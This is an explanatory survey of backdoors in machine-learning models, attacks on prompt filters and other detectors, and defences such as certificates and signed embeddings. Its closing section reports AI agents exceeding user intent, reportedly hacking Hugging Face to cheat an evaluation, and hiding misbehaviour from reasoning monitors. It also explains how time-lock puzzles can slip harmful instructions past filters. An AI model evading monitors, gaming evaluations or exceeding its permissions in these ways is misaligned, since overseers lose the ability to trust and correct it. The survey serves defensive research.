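The total variation distance between two sources is the largest advantage any test can have, even with unlimited computing power. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the formal definition, in which both sources depend on a size n, such as the length of a string. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if, for every fixed power k, it is smaller than 1/nᵏ once n is large enough.

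The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. Suppose it turns 128 random bits into 1,000. There are 2^128 seeds, so it can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000 possible strings, fewer than one in 10^262. With unlimited computing power, a test could list every possible output and flag any string on the list. It would catch every output and almost never flag a truly random string, so the total variation distance between the generator's outputs and truly random strings is almost exactly 1. But a computer that tried a trillion seeds a second would need about 10^19 years to finish the list. For a well-designed generator, researchers know of no feasible test that does noticeably better than guessing.

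Nobody has proved that such a test is impossible. Pseudorandom generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Whether one-way functions exist has been an open question since the 1970s (*Inside the quest for unbreakable encryption*, MIT Technology Review, 2023). Cryptographic limits on detectors therefore depend on the assumption that certain problems are hard.

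If an attacker's inputs are computationally indistinguishable from ordinary ones, no score a detector can feasibly compute will have an AUROC noticeably above 0.5. Pooling observations barely helps, provided a computer can quickly generate samples from both sources. If no efficient test has an advantage above δ on one observation, none has an advantage above about n × δ on n independent observations. With δ at 10^−18, a million observations raise the limit only to 10^−12. To distinguish the inputs, the defender needs either much more computing or information the attacker meant to keep secret, such as the seed.

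### Backdoors that no efficient test reveals

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applications, but these almost never contain a trigger by chance.

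If one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and a bank that can only query the backdoored classifier cannot find any input on which it differs from the original. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier treats a valid signature as a trigger, so even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one. An expert who reads the weights may find the part of the model that checks signatures. That would not help the expert produce a trigger, but it could help the bank recognise one.

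Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that stays hidden from someone with all the weights and training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which a network's first layer uses fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The trainer replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern but look random to every efficient test. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers.

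This makes robustness hard to certify. If a training method of this kind produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier that had an adversarial example for every input, and no efficient test could tell the two apart.

But the result covers only networks with one hidden layer, and in most modern networks training adjusts every layer. The client can also block the attack by supplying the random numbers and checking that the trainer used them. Proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data is not enough, because the tampering affects only the random numbers.

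### The 2026 implementation

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software. Their main backdoored classifier took 64 numbers as input and used 1,200 random features. It was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean classifier trained on the same data. The real key changed 86.9% of the backdoored classifier's answers, and at least 99.8% after the researchers adjusted one setting.

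A random fake key changed about 49% of the answers. Collins and colleagues treat this as chance level, which shows that the real key matters. The 49% rate also suggests that the classifier was very unstable, since someone without the key could probably change an answer after two or three random attempts. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that, in the original design, an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The key may therefore give its owner little extra power.

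Collins and colleagues then ran six tests for signs of the backdoor. Three compared the first-layer weights with ordinary random numbers, and three compared the behaviour of backdoored and clean classifiers. None showed a significant difference, even when the trigger worked almost every time. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, the researchers also compared two clean classifiers and again found no difference. That is evidence that the tests don't raise false alarms, but it doesn't show that they would detect a real backdoor. Trying them on a backdoor known to be detectable would have been more informative.

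The theorem covers every efficient test, and the six standard ones are a small sample of those. The largest classifier took only 128 inputs, and its key altered at most 40 of them. Problems that are hard at large sizes can be easy at small ones, so a test designed to find this particular pattern might succeed on these classifiers. Collins and colleagues do not claim that their classifiers were large enough to be secure.

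They also left several defences untested: choosing each query based on earlier answers, training the classifier further, adding noise to its inputs, and checking stored inputs for signs of the backdoor. Because the key holder makes the same change every time, a tester might find the pattern in stored inputs even if they could never find it from the classifier itself.

### Hiding a backdoor from unlimited computing

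Bogdanov and colleagues prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor in some deep networks even from a tester with unlimited computing power. The first layer of these networks compresses n inputs into m values using fixed random numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The total variation distance between networks with and without the backdoor is then roughly √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors, so they are hard to tell apart when m is much smaller than n.

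The key lets its holder change any input into a different one that the network treats as almost identical. Honestly trained networks contain such pairs too, but finding one without the key is computationally infeasible under standard assumptions about lattices.

In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 values. The square root of 256/784 is already 0.57, so the theorem gives little assurance that this backdoor was hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues present the demonstration only as a proof of concept and did not estimate the actual distance.

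Less is certain about ordinary image classifiers. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) report a backdoor that survived five defences. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no efficient test can find it. They also criticise a proof by Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues because it compares the backdoored model with a version of the original that has random noise in its weights, rather than with the original.

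### Backdoors planted through training data

Many attackers cannot choose a model's weights or random numbers but can slip bad examples into its training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of those examples cannot get the same kind of protection.

Suppose an attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary, and a model trained on them learns to follow the attacker's secret rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training process and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way.

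Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When learning the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The defender still needs labelled triggers, perhaps from an investigation after an attack, and a careful attacker may make them rare. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness of training, as Goldwasser and colleagues' dishonest trainer does.

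### Filters with less computing than the model

Companies often put a small filter that takes little compute in front of a large language model to block harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter cannot protect every possible model.

Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message. It is quick to make, and anyone can open it, but only after a long computation that extra processors cannot speed up. Ball and colleagues show that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a source of harmful prompts and a model that will act on them, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The harmful instruction is inside a puzzle that the model has time to open and the filter does not. A perplexity filter would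 not help, because the harmful prompts look as if they came from the harmless source.

The theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would also have to ensure the filter itself was safe. This is a fair objection to running such a filter on every prompt, but a defender could still run a slow check on a sample of prompts or examine stored prompts later. In principle, an investigator could solve the puzzle with the same computation the model uses.

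The model in the proof is also unusual, because it solves puzzles in its prompts and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem proves that filters that use little compute fail for some models, a weaker claim than the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). However, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) builds on the theorem and reports a way past filters in deployed systems.

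Ball and colleagues prove that if the model cooperates with the attacker and the two share a secret key, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful prompts, even if it has more computing power than the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. A similar result holds when the model has a public key that the filter can also see, assuming that public-key encryption is secure.

They also prove a limit on filters that check a model's answers. For any model, there is another with a similar running time whose answers are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers. The proof constructs both the second model and the standard of harm, so it has little bearing on harms that a reader can easily recognise, such as clear instructions for making a bomb. It is more relevant to harms that are hard to foresee, such as those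 of a complicated business plan.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks a source of inputs and an original function from some class.
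2. Chance picks one input from that source to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description. The trigger in step 2 must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could easily make the two cases look alike.

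With unlimited computing, whether the defender can win depends on how rich the class of functions is. Christiano and colleagues measure richness by VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

To check a suspicious input, the defender uses the function it received to label a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from that sample, and uses the new function to predict the answer. The sample is small enough that it usually misses every altered input, so the prediction usually matches the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the received function's answer, the defender raises an alarm.

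For example, suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker may alter one input in a million. The proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, and the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time. If the attacker may alter one input in a thousand, the proof gives no guarantee.

This general method takes exponential time. Whether an efficient defender can win depends on the class:

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender recognise triggers? |
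|---|---|
| Any class that a computer can learn efficiently | Yes, if the altered share is small enough |
| Decision trees of limited size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time needed to run the tree once |
| Shallow circuits | Unknown |
| All circuits of practical size | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and gives its answer at the end of the path, called a leaf. To detect a trigger, the defender only has to count the questions on its path. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change its answer on no more than one input in 2^60. Every input that follows the trigger's path in both the original and the altered tree gets a different answer from each, so at most one input in 2^60 can follow both paths. The two paths must therefore contain at least 60 questions in total, and at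 least one must contain 30 or more.

The trigger was chosen at random after the attacker had fixed the original tree, so the long path is almost certainly in the altered tree. The probability that a random input follows a path of 30 or more questions in the original tree is at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. Flagging every input that follows a path that long therefore catches nearly every trigger and almost never raises a false alarm. This defence ignores the function's answer and looks only at how the function reached it. Mechanistic anomaly detection also relies on how a model reaches its answers.

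In general circuits, the attacker can hide the change with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code reveals almost nothing beyond what it does. If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the attacker has altered only a single input.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof, although a trained network may be hard to understand in a looser sense. They study the game partly as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well only when it sees signs that it is in training. The analogy is imperfect because the inputs on which such a system misbehaves are not random. However, its developers would have the whole training record, which might reveal what is hidden in the final network.

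### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without first checking whether a model has one. In a simple method from Goldwasser and colleagues' paper on undetectable backdoors, the defender averages the model's answers over many copies of an input, each with random noise added. If the correct answer changes only gradually as the input changes, this cancels the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise, with little loss of accuracy. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can get around this defense by making a larger change to the input.

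*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this weakness by querying the model on inputs that may be far from the suspicious one. Its example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs.

Suppose the program works with numbers from 0 to 99 and starts again from 0 after 99. To find 38 + 45 safely, the user picks a random number, say 71, and asks for 38 + 71, which is 9, and 45 − 71, which is 74. The user then asks for 9 + 74 and gets the correct answer, 83. All three replies are right in the same attempt at least 55% of the time, so after many attempts with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct, and the user doesn't need to find out which questions the program gets wrong.

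The same approach works on some backdoored models because a backdoor has to leave the model accurate on ordinary inputs. If the defender's questions look like random ordinary inputs, most of the answers will be correct. Combining them into an answer for the suspicious input is harder, because the correct answers must follow a known pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this is possible when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. They make no assumptions about the model that the defender cannot check, but they do not show that tasks such as recognising photographs have such a pattern.

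## Defences built with a knowledgeable attacker in mind

A defender who queries a model at random points can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without recognising it. Other defenders still try to catch the attacker, but they change what the attacker has to do to succeed. They measure something the attack needs, hide part of the detector, prove a limit that no attack can exceed, or check where an input came from instead of how it looks.

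### Features the attack cannot do without

A detector is hardest to evade when evading it makes the attack less effective. An intruder can easily pad a trace with harmless system calls, so a detector that padding can defeat is weak. If a detector measures the damage itself, the attacker can lower the score only by doing less damage.

In June 2026, Chen, Ji and Guo tested this idea on robots in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*. Some robots use a world model, a network that predicts the next few moments from the current camera image. A planner or safety check may rely on this prediction without comparing it with what really happens. The researchers altered the camera image slightly to spoil the prediction. They measured corruption as one minus the cosine similarity between the spoiled and original predictions, so zero means no effect.

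The detector uses the world model itself. The model makes a prediction by starting from noise and removing it in steps, which requires it to learn what natural futures look like. The detector measures how much the model would still correct a finished prediction. Corrupted predictions need more correction than natural ones, which need little. Against an attacker who ignored the detector, it caught 62% of corrupted predictions at the smallest of three attack budgets and all of them at the two larger ones, with a false positive rate of 5%.

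The researchers then gave the attacker the combined goal of corrupting the prediction and keeping the detector's score low. The weight λ sets the importance of avoiding detection.

| λ | Corruption | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

The results support a weaker claim than Chen, Ji and Guo's conclusion that the defence holds because an attacker who evades the detector loses the corruption. With λ at 2, the detector does worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.31, yet the attack keeps 56% of its effect. The remaining corruption of 0.156 is still above 0.1, which the researchers used in a separate test as one cutoff for calling a prediction untrustworthy. The attacker also needs only an AUROC close to 0.5, which a λ between 0.5 and 2 would probably have achieved while keeping more of the corruption.

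The attacker was not especially strong either. The test used four weights and four tasks on one robot model in simulation. The combined goal rewards the attacker for looking more normal than necessary, a weakness that Bryniarski and colleagues also found in tests of image detectors. A better attack would maximise corruption while staying just below the alarm threshold.

In principle, an attacker can also avoid the trade-off, because a wrong prediction can still look natural if it shows a plausible future that won't happen. The researchers found it hard to steer the prediction towards a completely different scene, and all eight attempts failed to fool a verifier. But when they aimed for the future that would follow from a different instruction in the same scene, all five attempts succeeded. A detector of unnatural predictions may miss that kind of attack.

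It is also unclear how much corruption an attacker needs. The success rate of one robot, which kept correcting itself from new camera images, fell only from 97.8% to 96.6%. Another, which chose actions by comparing predictions, went from 11 successes in 20 attempts to one. When only the step that compares predictions received the altered image, at a larger budget, the second robot succeeded 12 times in 20. When only the step that carries out the action received it, the robot failed every time. An attacker might therefore make this robot fail without corrupting the predictions that its planner compares, in which case a detector that checks only those predictions would not force any trade-off.

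### Tracking a series of queries

Some attackers can't see inside a classifier and have to find an adversarial example by trial and error. If the classifier returns only a class name, this can take tens of thousands of very similar queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries so that the defender can catch the attacker during the search. Such a detector is called stateful because its answer depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

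An attacker can learn which small change helps by comparing the answers to two nearly identical images. Sending images that are further apart avoids the similarity alarm, but each comparison then gives less precise information. Chen, Carlini and Wagner introduced query blinding, a class of attacks that try to evade their own defence by disguising related queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that later attacks adjust the direction and size of each step to keep the queries just far enough apart.

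A defender can respond by flagging pairs of images that are less alike, but this catches more innocent users. A security camera, for example, sends thousands of nearly identical frames. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors and analyses how the trade-off with false positives affects an attacker's search.

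The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* adds a second check to reduce false alarms. After finding a group of similar queries, it checks how the classifier's probabilities change between queries. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the probabilities should follow a pattern over time. The researchers expect the probabilities for innocent camera frames to vary independently. That may not hold when a camera films a slow-moving object, since the probabilities could drift steadily as the object crosses the scene.

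In tests on mixtures of innocent and hostile queries, the detector found every attack, with a false positive rate of at most 6%. The corresponding figures reported for other leading detectors were 97% and 42%. This is a large improvement, but 6% is still high for a public service. If one user in a thousand were an attacker and the same rates applied to users, the service would flag about 60 innocent people for every attacker.

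The defender must also connect the attacker's queries to each other. A detector that keeps a separate history for each account fails if the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts. Blacklight avoids this by comparing each query with earlier queries from all accounts. To do this quickly, it reduces small pieces of each image to short codes, called hashes, and compares only some of them. The paper introducing the newer detector shows that an attacker can exploit this shortcut by making similar images whose hashes don't match. The newer detector therefore adds secret random values before calculating the hashes, so that the attacker can't predict which images will match.

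### Keeping part of the detector secret

Hidden random values are useful only if the attacker needs to know them, as with Anagram's secret mask. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, apply the idea to images. Their detector has a secret list of bits, one for each colour value in the image, and works as follows:

1. It multiplies each colour value, which lies between 0 and 1, by a power of ten and drops the remaining fraction.
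2. It rounds the result to a neighbouring prime number, down if the secret bit is 0 and up if it is 1. With two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the rounded value is 0.37 or 0.41.
3. It finds the image's nearest neighbours among ordinary images twice, using the classifier's features and then using the rounded values.
4. It measures how much the two sets of neighbours disagree, and a small trained classifier decides whether to raise an alarm.

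An adversarial change greatly alters the features a classifier computes for an image but hardly alters the image's colours. The image should therefore gain neighbours from the wrong class when images are compared by features, but not when they are compared by colour.

On CIFAR-10, the detector correctly sorted ordinary and altered images 95–98% of the time for 12 of 13 standard attacks, and 85.7% of the time for the other, blurring. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew everything except the secret bits. This attacker guessed many possible sets of bits and searched for an image that would, on average, stay close to the original in both comparisons. Detection fell to 84–90% across three small datasets.

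The proofs assume that a change of a given size shifts the classifier's features by a predictable amount. An adaptive attacker looks for changes that shift them less, so the proofs do not guarantee this result, despite the title.

The secret may also matter less than the design suggests. Kaul and colleagues varied the precision of the rounding from three decimal places to eight, and average accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7%. With eight places, neighbouring primes are never more than 220 apart, so a secret bit changes a colour value by about two millionths at most. Unless a later step magnifies that difference, ignoring the secret would barely hinder an attacker. The researchers regard the secret prime rounding as essential, and they found that evenly spaced rounding reduced accuracy from 94% to 62%. But that comparison changed the rounding rule and did not test whether keeping the bits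 secret from the attacker makes a difference.

The adaptive attacker never had the bits, so the 84–90% figure doesn't show how well the detector would perform if the bits leaked. An attacker with the bits could calculate the exact rounded image and search against the real detector instead of an average over guesses. The defender could recover by choosing new bits and retraining the last step, but only after discovering the leak.

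An attacker who can see which inputs raise an alarm can also get around a secret without stealing it. The attacker learns a little about the hidden bits from each reply, but may not need to work them out, since one image that passes is enough. If one attempt in ten succeeds, ten different attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. If the secret is fixed, an image that passes once will pass every time.

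Drawing new random values for each input prevents the attacker from learning a fixed secret, which is why Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of randomness in their guidelines. But it also lets an attacker succeed by submitting the same input repeatedly. If an image has a 90% chance of raising an alarm each time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. A detector without randomness that flagged the image once would flag it every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) warns of this problem and recommends avoiding randomness where possible.

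Attackers can detect a randomised defence by sending the same input more than once. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who did this and discarded any input that received inconsistent answers. This raised the attack's success rate by 16.7%. Keeping part of a defence secret is therefore most useful when the attacker gets few attempts or can't see the results, as when a service limits queries or reviews suspicious inputs without telling the sender.

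### Certificates for unfamiliar images

A detector that has survived many attacks may still fail against a better one. A certificate removes that doubt for changes up to a certain size by proving that none of them can push the detector's score beyond a certain value.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, certify an upper limit on a classifier's confidence on images unlike its training data. They use interval bound propagation, which replaces each colour value with the range an attacker could give it and calculates the resulting range at every layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its largest possible value is 1.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.9 and its smallest is 0.8 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.9. Repeating this through the network gives the limit on the final confidence.

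The GOOD training method trains a classifier to keep the upper limit on its confidence low around a large collection of out-of-distribution images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier is given a picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its ten classes. However an attacker changes the picture within the budget, the classifier's confidence in any class stays below 22.7%. With ten classes, the highest confidence can't be lower than 10%.

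The table shows one set of foreign images for each classifier. No attack on those images within the budget can push the AUROC below the guaranteed value. An ordinary classifier lacks GOOD's certificate, so its guaranteed value is zero.

| Training images | Budget per pixel (scale of 0 to 1) | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, GOOD | Foreign images | AUROC, no attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
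| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | Clothing | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.03 | 95.5% | 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 0.01 | 90.1% | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.423 |

The guarantee for house numbers is excellent at a budget of nearly 8/255. For CIFAR-10, the budget is only about 2.5/255 and the guaranteed AUROC is worse than guessing, but it is still higher than the 0.110 that outlier exposure scored under an actual attack.

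The CIFAR-10 classifier in the table was trained with the certificate applied only to the easiest 80% of the foreign images. Applying it to all of them raised the guaranteed AUROC to 0.542 but lowered the AUROC on unaltered images to 0.700. Some of the supposedly foreign training images showed CIFAR-10 objects, so the classifier could satisfy the certificate on those only by becoming less confident about real CIFAR-10 images too.

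GOOD is less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a standard deeper network. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) reports an accuracy of 87.39% for a retrained GOOD and 95.01% for the standard network. Deeper networks classify better, but the limits GOOD computes become too loose to be useful in them. The comparison in which GOOD appeared to lose no accuracy used a fairly shallow network for both classifiers.

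Their own method, ProoD, avoids most of this cost by using two networks. A standard classifier identifies the object, and a small certified network estimates the probability q that the image belongs to the training distribution. With K classes, the final probability of a class is

q × (classifier's probability) + (1 − q) / K

Suppose there are ten classes and the certificate proves that q cannot exceed 0.3 near a particular foreign image. Even if an attacker raises the classifier's confidence to 100%, the final confidence is at most 0.3 + 0.7/10, or 37%.

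ProoD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, almost the same as the standard network's. With house numbers as the foreign images, its AUROC was 0.983 without an attack and at least 0.533 under any attack within a budget of 0.01. A version for larger photographs of animals was 97.25% accurate, with guaranteed AUROCs between 0.575 and 0.674 against flowers, cars and aircraft. For a classifier with 100 classes, the guaranteed AUROC was no higher than 0.225 on any set of foreign images.

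These guarantees are modest, but they can be worth more than a better experimental result. Meinke and colleagues attacked two earlier defences, ATOM and ACET, that had looked robust in their designers' tests. Against house numbers, the AUROCs fell to 0.241 and 0.046. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC is 0.533, and no attack within the stated budget can push it lower. The researchers' own attacks came within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed values, so the guarantees were not overly pessimistic.

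An earlier method, from Meinke and Hein's *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019), guarantees low confidence far from the training data, as ProoD also does. This guarantee matters because many standard networks become more confident as an input moves further from the training data. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the earlier method's guarantees were of no use against small changes to each pixel of a realistic image.

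ProoD still needs suitable foreign images for training, and its certificate covers only small changes to each pixel of a foreign image. It does not cover rotations or added patches. A guaranteed AUROC is also a poor guide to performance at a practical threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including theirs, can give a useful guarantee on the share of altered foreign images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images.

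### Checking origin instead of appearance

Sometimes the defender can avoid judging inputs by their appearance. Many companies let language models search their documents by turning each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, May 2026) examined whether statistical detectors could spot altered embeddings.

Wanger used two standard detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats points that become isolated after only a few splits as unusual. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a region that contains most of the normal data. An adaptive attacker with full access to one detector searched for changes that would make the embeddings look more normal to that detector. The table gives the AUROCs at the largest budget.

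| Change to the embeddings | Isolation forest | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| Search against the isolation forest | 0.103 | 0.383 |
| Search against the one-class SVM | 0.000 | 0.000 |

After the search against the SVM, the altered embeddings scored as more normal than the clean ones on both detectors, so running both would not have helped. A detector that also flagged suspiciously normal scores might have caught these embeddings, but the attacker could have stopped the search earlier, when the scores were average.

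The test was small, with 200 embeddings in each group, and measured only evasion. Unlike the robot study, it didn't measure whether the altered embeddings still served the attacker's purpose, so it could have missed a trade-off between the two. Wanger concludes that statistical detectors are useful as a first filter but defenders should not rely on them to protect the data.

Wanger's alternative, VectorPin, records where each embedding came from:

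1. When the embedding model produces a list of numbers, the system calculates a hash of the list and another of the original text. Any change to either one gives a different hash.
2. It adds the model's name and the time, and signs the whole record with a secret key.
3. Before anyone uses the stored embedding, a program checks the signature with a public key and calculates the hash again.

If someone alters even one number after signing, the hashes no longer match, even if the new embedding looks ordinary, so the attacker gains nothing by studying the normal data. This protection follows from the design of the signature, so Wanger does not present it as an experimental result.

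A VectorPin signature proves that an embedding hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the embedding was harmless when signed. An attacker who steals the key can sign anything. The system will also sign an embedding that was altered before signing or made from an altered document. This is a serious limit in Wanger's main scenario, where the attacker is an insider who can write to the system that creates the embeddings, because VectorPin stops that insider only if they do not also control what the system signs.

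An attacker may also be able to copy a valid embedding and its signature to another place in the database. To prevent this, the signed record has to include the embedding's intended location, but the current version makes including it optional. The check also requires an exact match, so it would raise false alarms in databases that save space by storing only an approximate version of each embedding.

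Signatures also require a source that can sign. A company can sign the embeddings it creates, but no one can sign the physical scene in front of a self-driving car, and a public image classifier has to accept photographs from strangers.

### What each defence needs

Good test results are not enough to show that one of these defences will work in a particular system. The defender also has to check that the following conditions hold there.

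| Defence | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Forced trade-off | The attacker cannot do the harm in any way that leaves the measured feature looking normal. |
| Query tracking | The attacker needs many related queries to this system, and the defender can connect them without flagging too many innocent users. |
| Secret randomness | Not knowing the secret makes the attack much harder, and the attacker cannot steal it, infer it or keep trying until an input passes. |
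| Certificate | The attacker makes only the kind and size of change that the proof covers, and the guaranteed result is good enough at the threshold in use. |
| Signature | The key is safe, the data was sound when the system signed it, and someone checks the signature before using the data. |

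## Monitors watching a model that may try to look typical

In the cases so far, someone outside a system tried to get something past its detector. AI developers also monitor their own models. Many models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and an agent may do things that neither its user nor its developer wanted. A monitor can compare an agent's actions with a record of normal ones, much as Forrest's detector did with system calls. A capable model that tried to avoid detection would have much in common with an adaptive attacker, but its developer would have some advantages that defenders against human attackers lack.

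### Where the comparison holds

Typical behaviour can be unsafe. When an agent reviews code and reports no problems, the report looks the same whether it is right or wrong. In Wagner and Soto's terms, the behaviour the monitor accepts overlaps with the behaviour that does harm. The overlap may be large for an agent with wide permissions because, like the intruders who log in with a stolen account and use standard tools, it can do harm without breaking in.

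The record of normal behaviour may also contain bad behaviour. OpenAI reported in the system card (safety report) for its GPT-5.6 models that these models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including taking actions nobody asked for, although this was still rare. A monitor trained on these models' logs would learn to treat some of those actions as normal. Anagram had the same weakness when an attack got into its training traffic. Using an older model's record doesn't solve the problem, because a new model may work differently for harmless reasons and set off false alarms.

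Past statistics also provide little information about a model that misbehaves only in rare conditions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the GPT-6 Astra model, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. If a model misbehaves only in a situation that arises once in a million tasks, a random sample of 54,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of containing that situation.

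If a sample of that size contained no misbehaviour, the developer could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1 in 18,000. At ten million tasks a day, that still allows more than 500 daily failures. This calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble the sample, so it gives no assurance about situations that have not yet arisen.

### Where the comparison may fail

A model may know much less about its monitor than the attackers in most of the research above knew about the detectors they attacked. Wagner and Soto had pH's source code, and the strongest attacks on image detectors used the detectors' parameters. A model whose developer has told it nothing about the monitor is closer to the zero-knowledge attacker.

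Developers can't rely on agents not knowing how they are monitored, because developers publish descriptions of their monitoring and agents can look for information. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goodfire, the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

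Attacks on image detectors used gradients or repeated queries to find inputs that evaded detection. A deployed model normally can't calculate a monitor's gradients and may never learn which of its actions raised an alarm. Training, however, can give a model this kind of feedback. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising models for bad intentions visible in their reasoning made them hide those intentions without stopping most of the misbehaviour.

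Developers can copy a model, which they can't do with a human intruder. They can run it thousands of times on the same task, changing one detail to see how the model's behaviour changes, without letting it affect anything real. The copies share the same parameters, so a flaw found in one is present in all of them.

Copies also give a misbehaving model more chances. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of attempts and 1,000 copies each make one. If the attempts are independent and nobody intervenes, about ten will succeed unnoticed. But the first attempt has a 99% chance of raising an alarm, and a developer who responds quickly can stop the rest. This favours the defender unless a single success would do unacceptable damage or the copies all act before anyone can respond.

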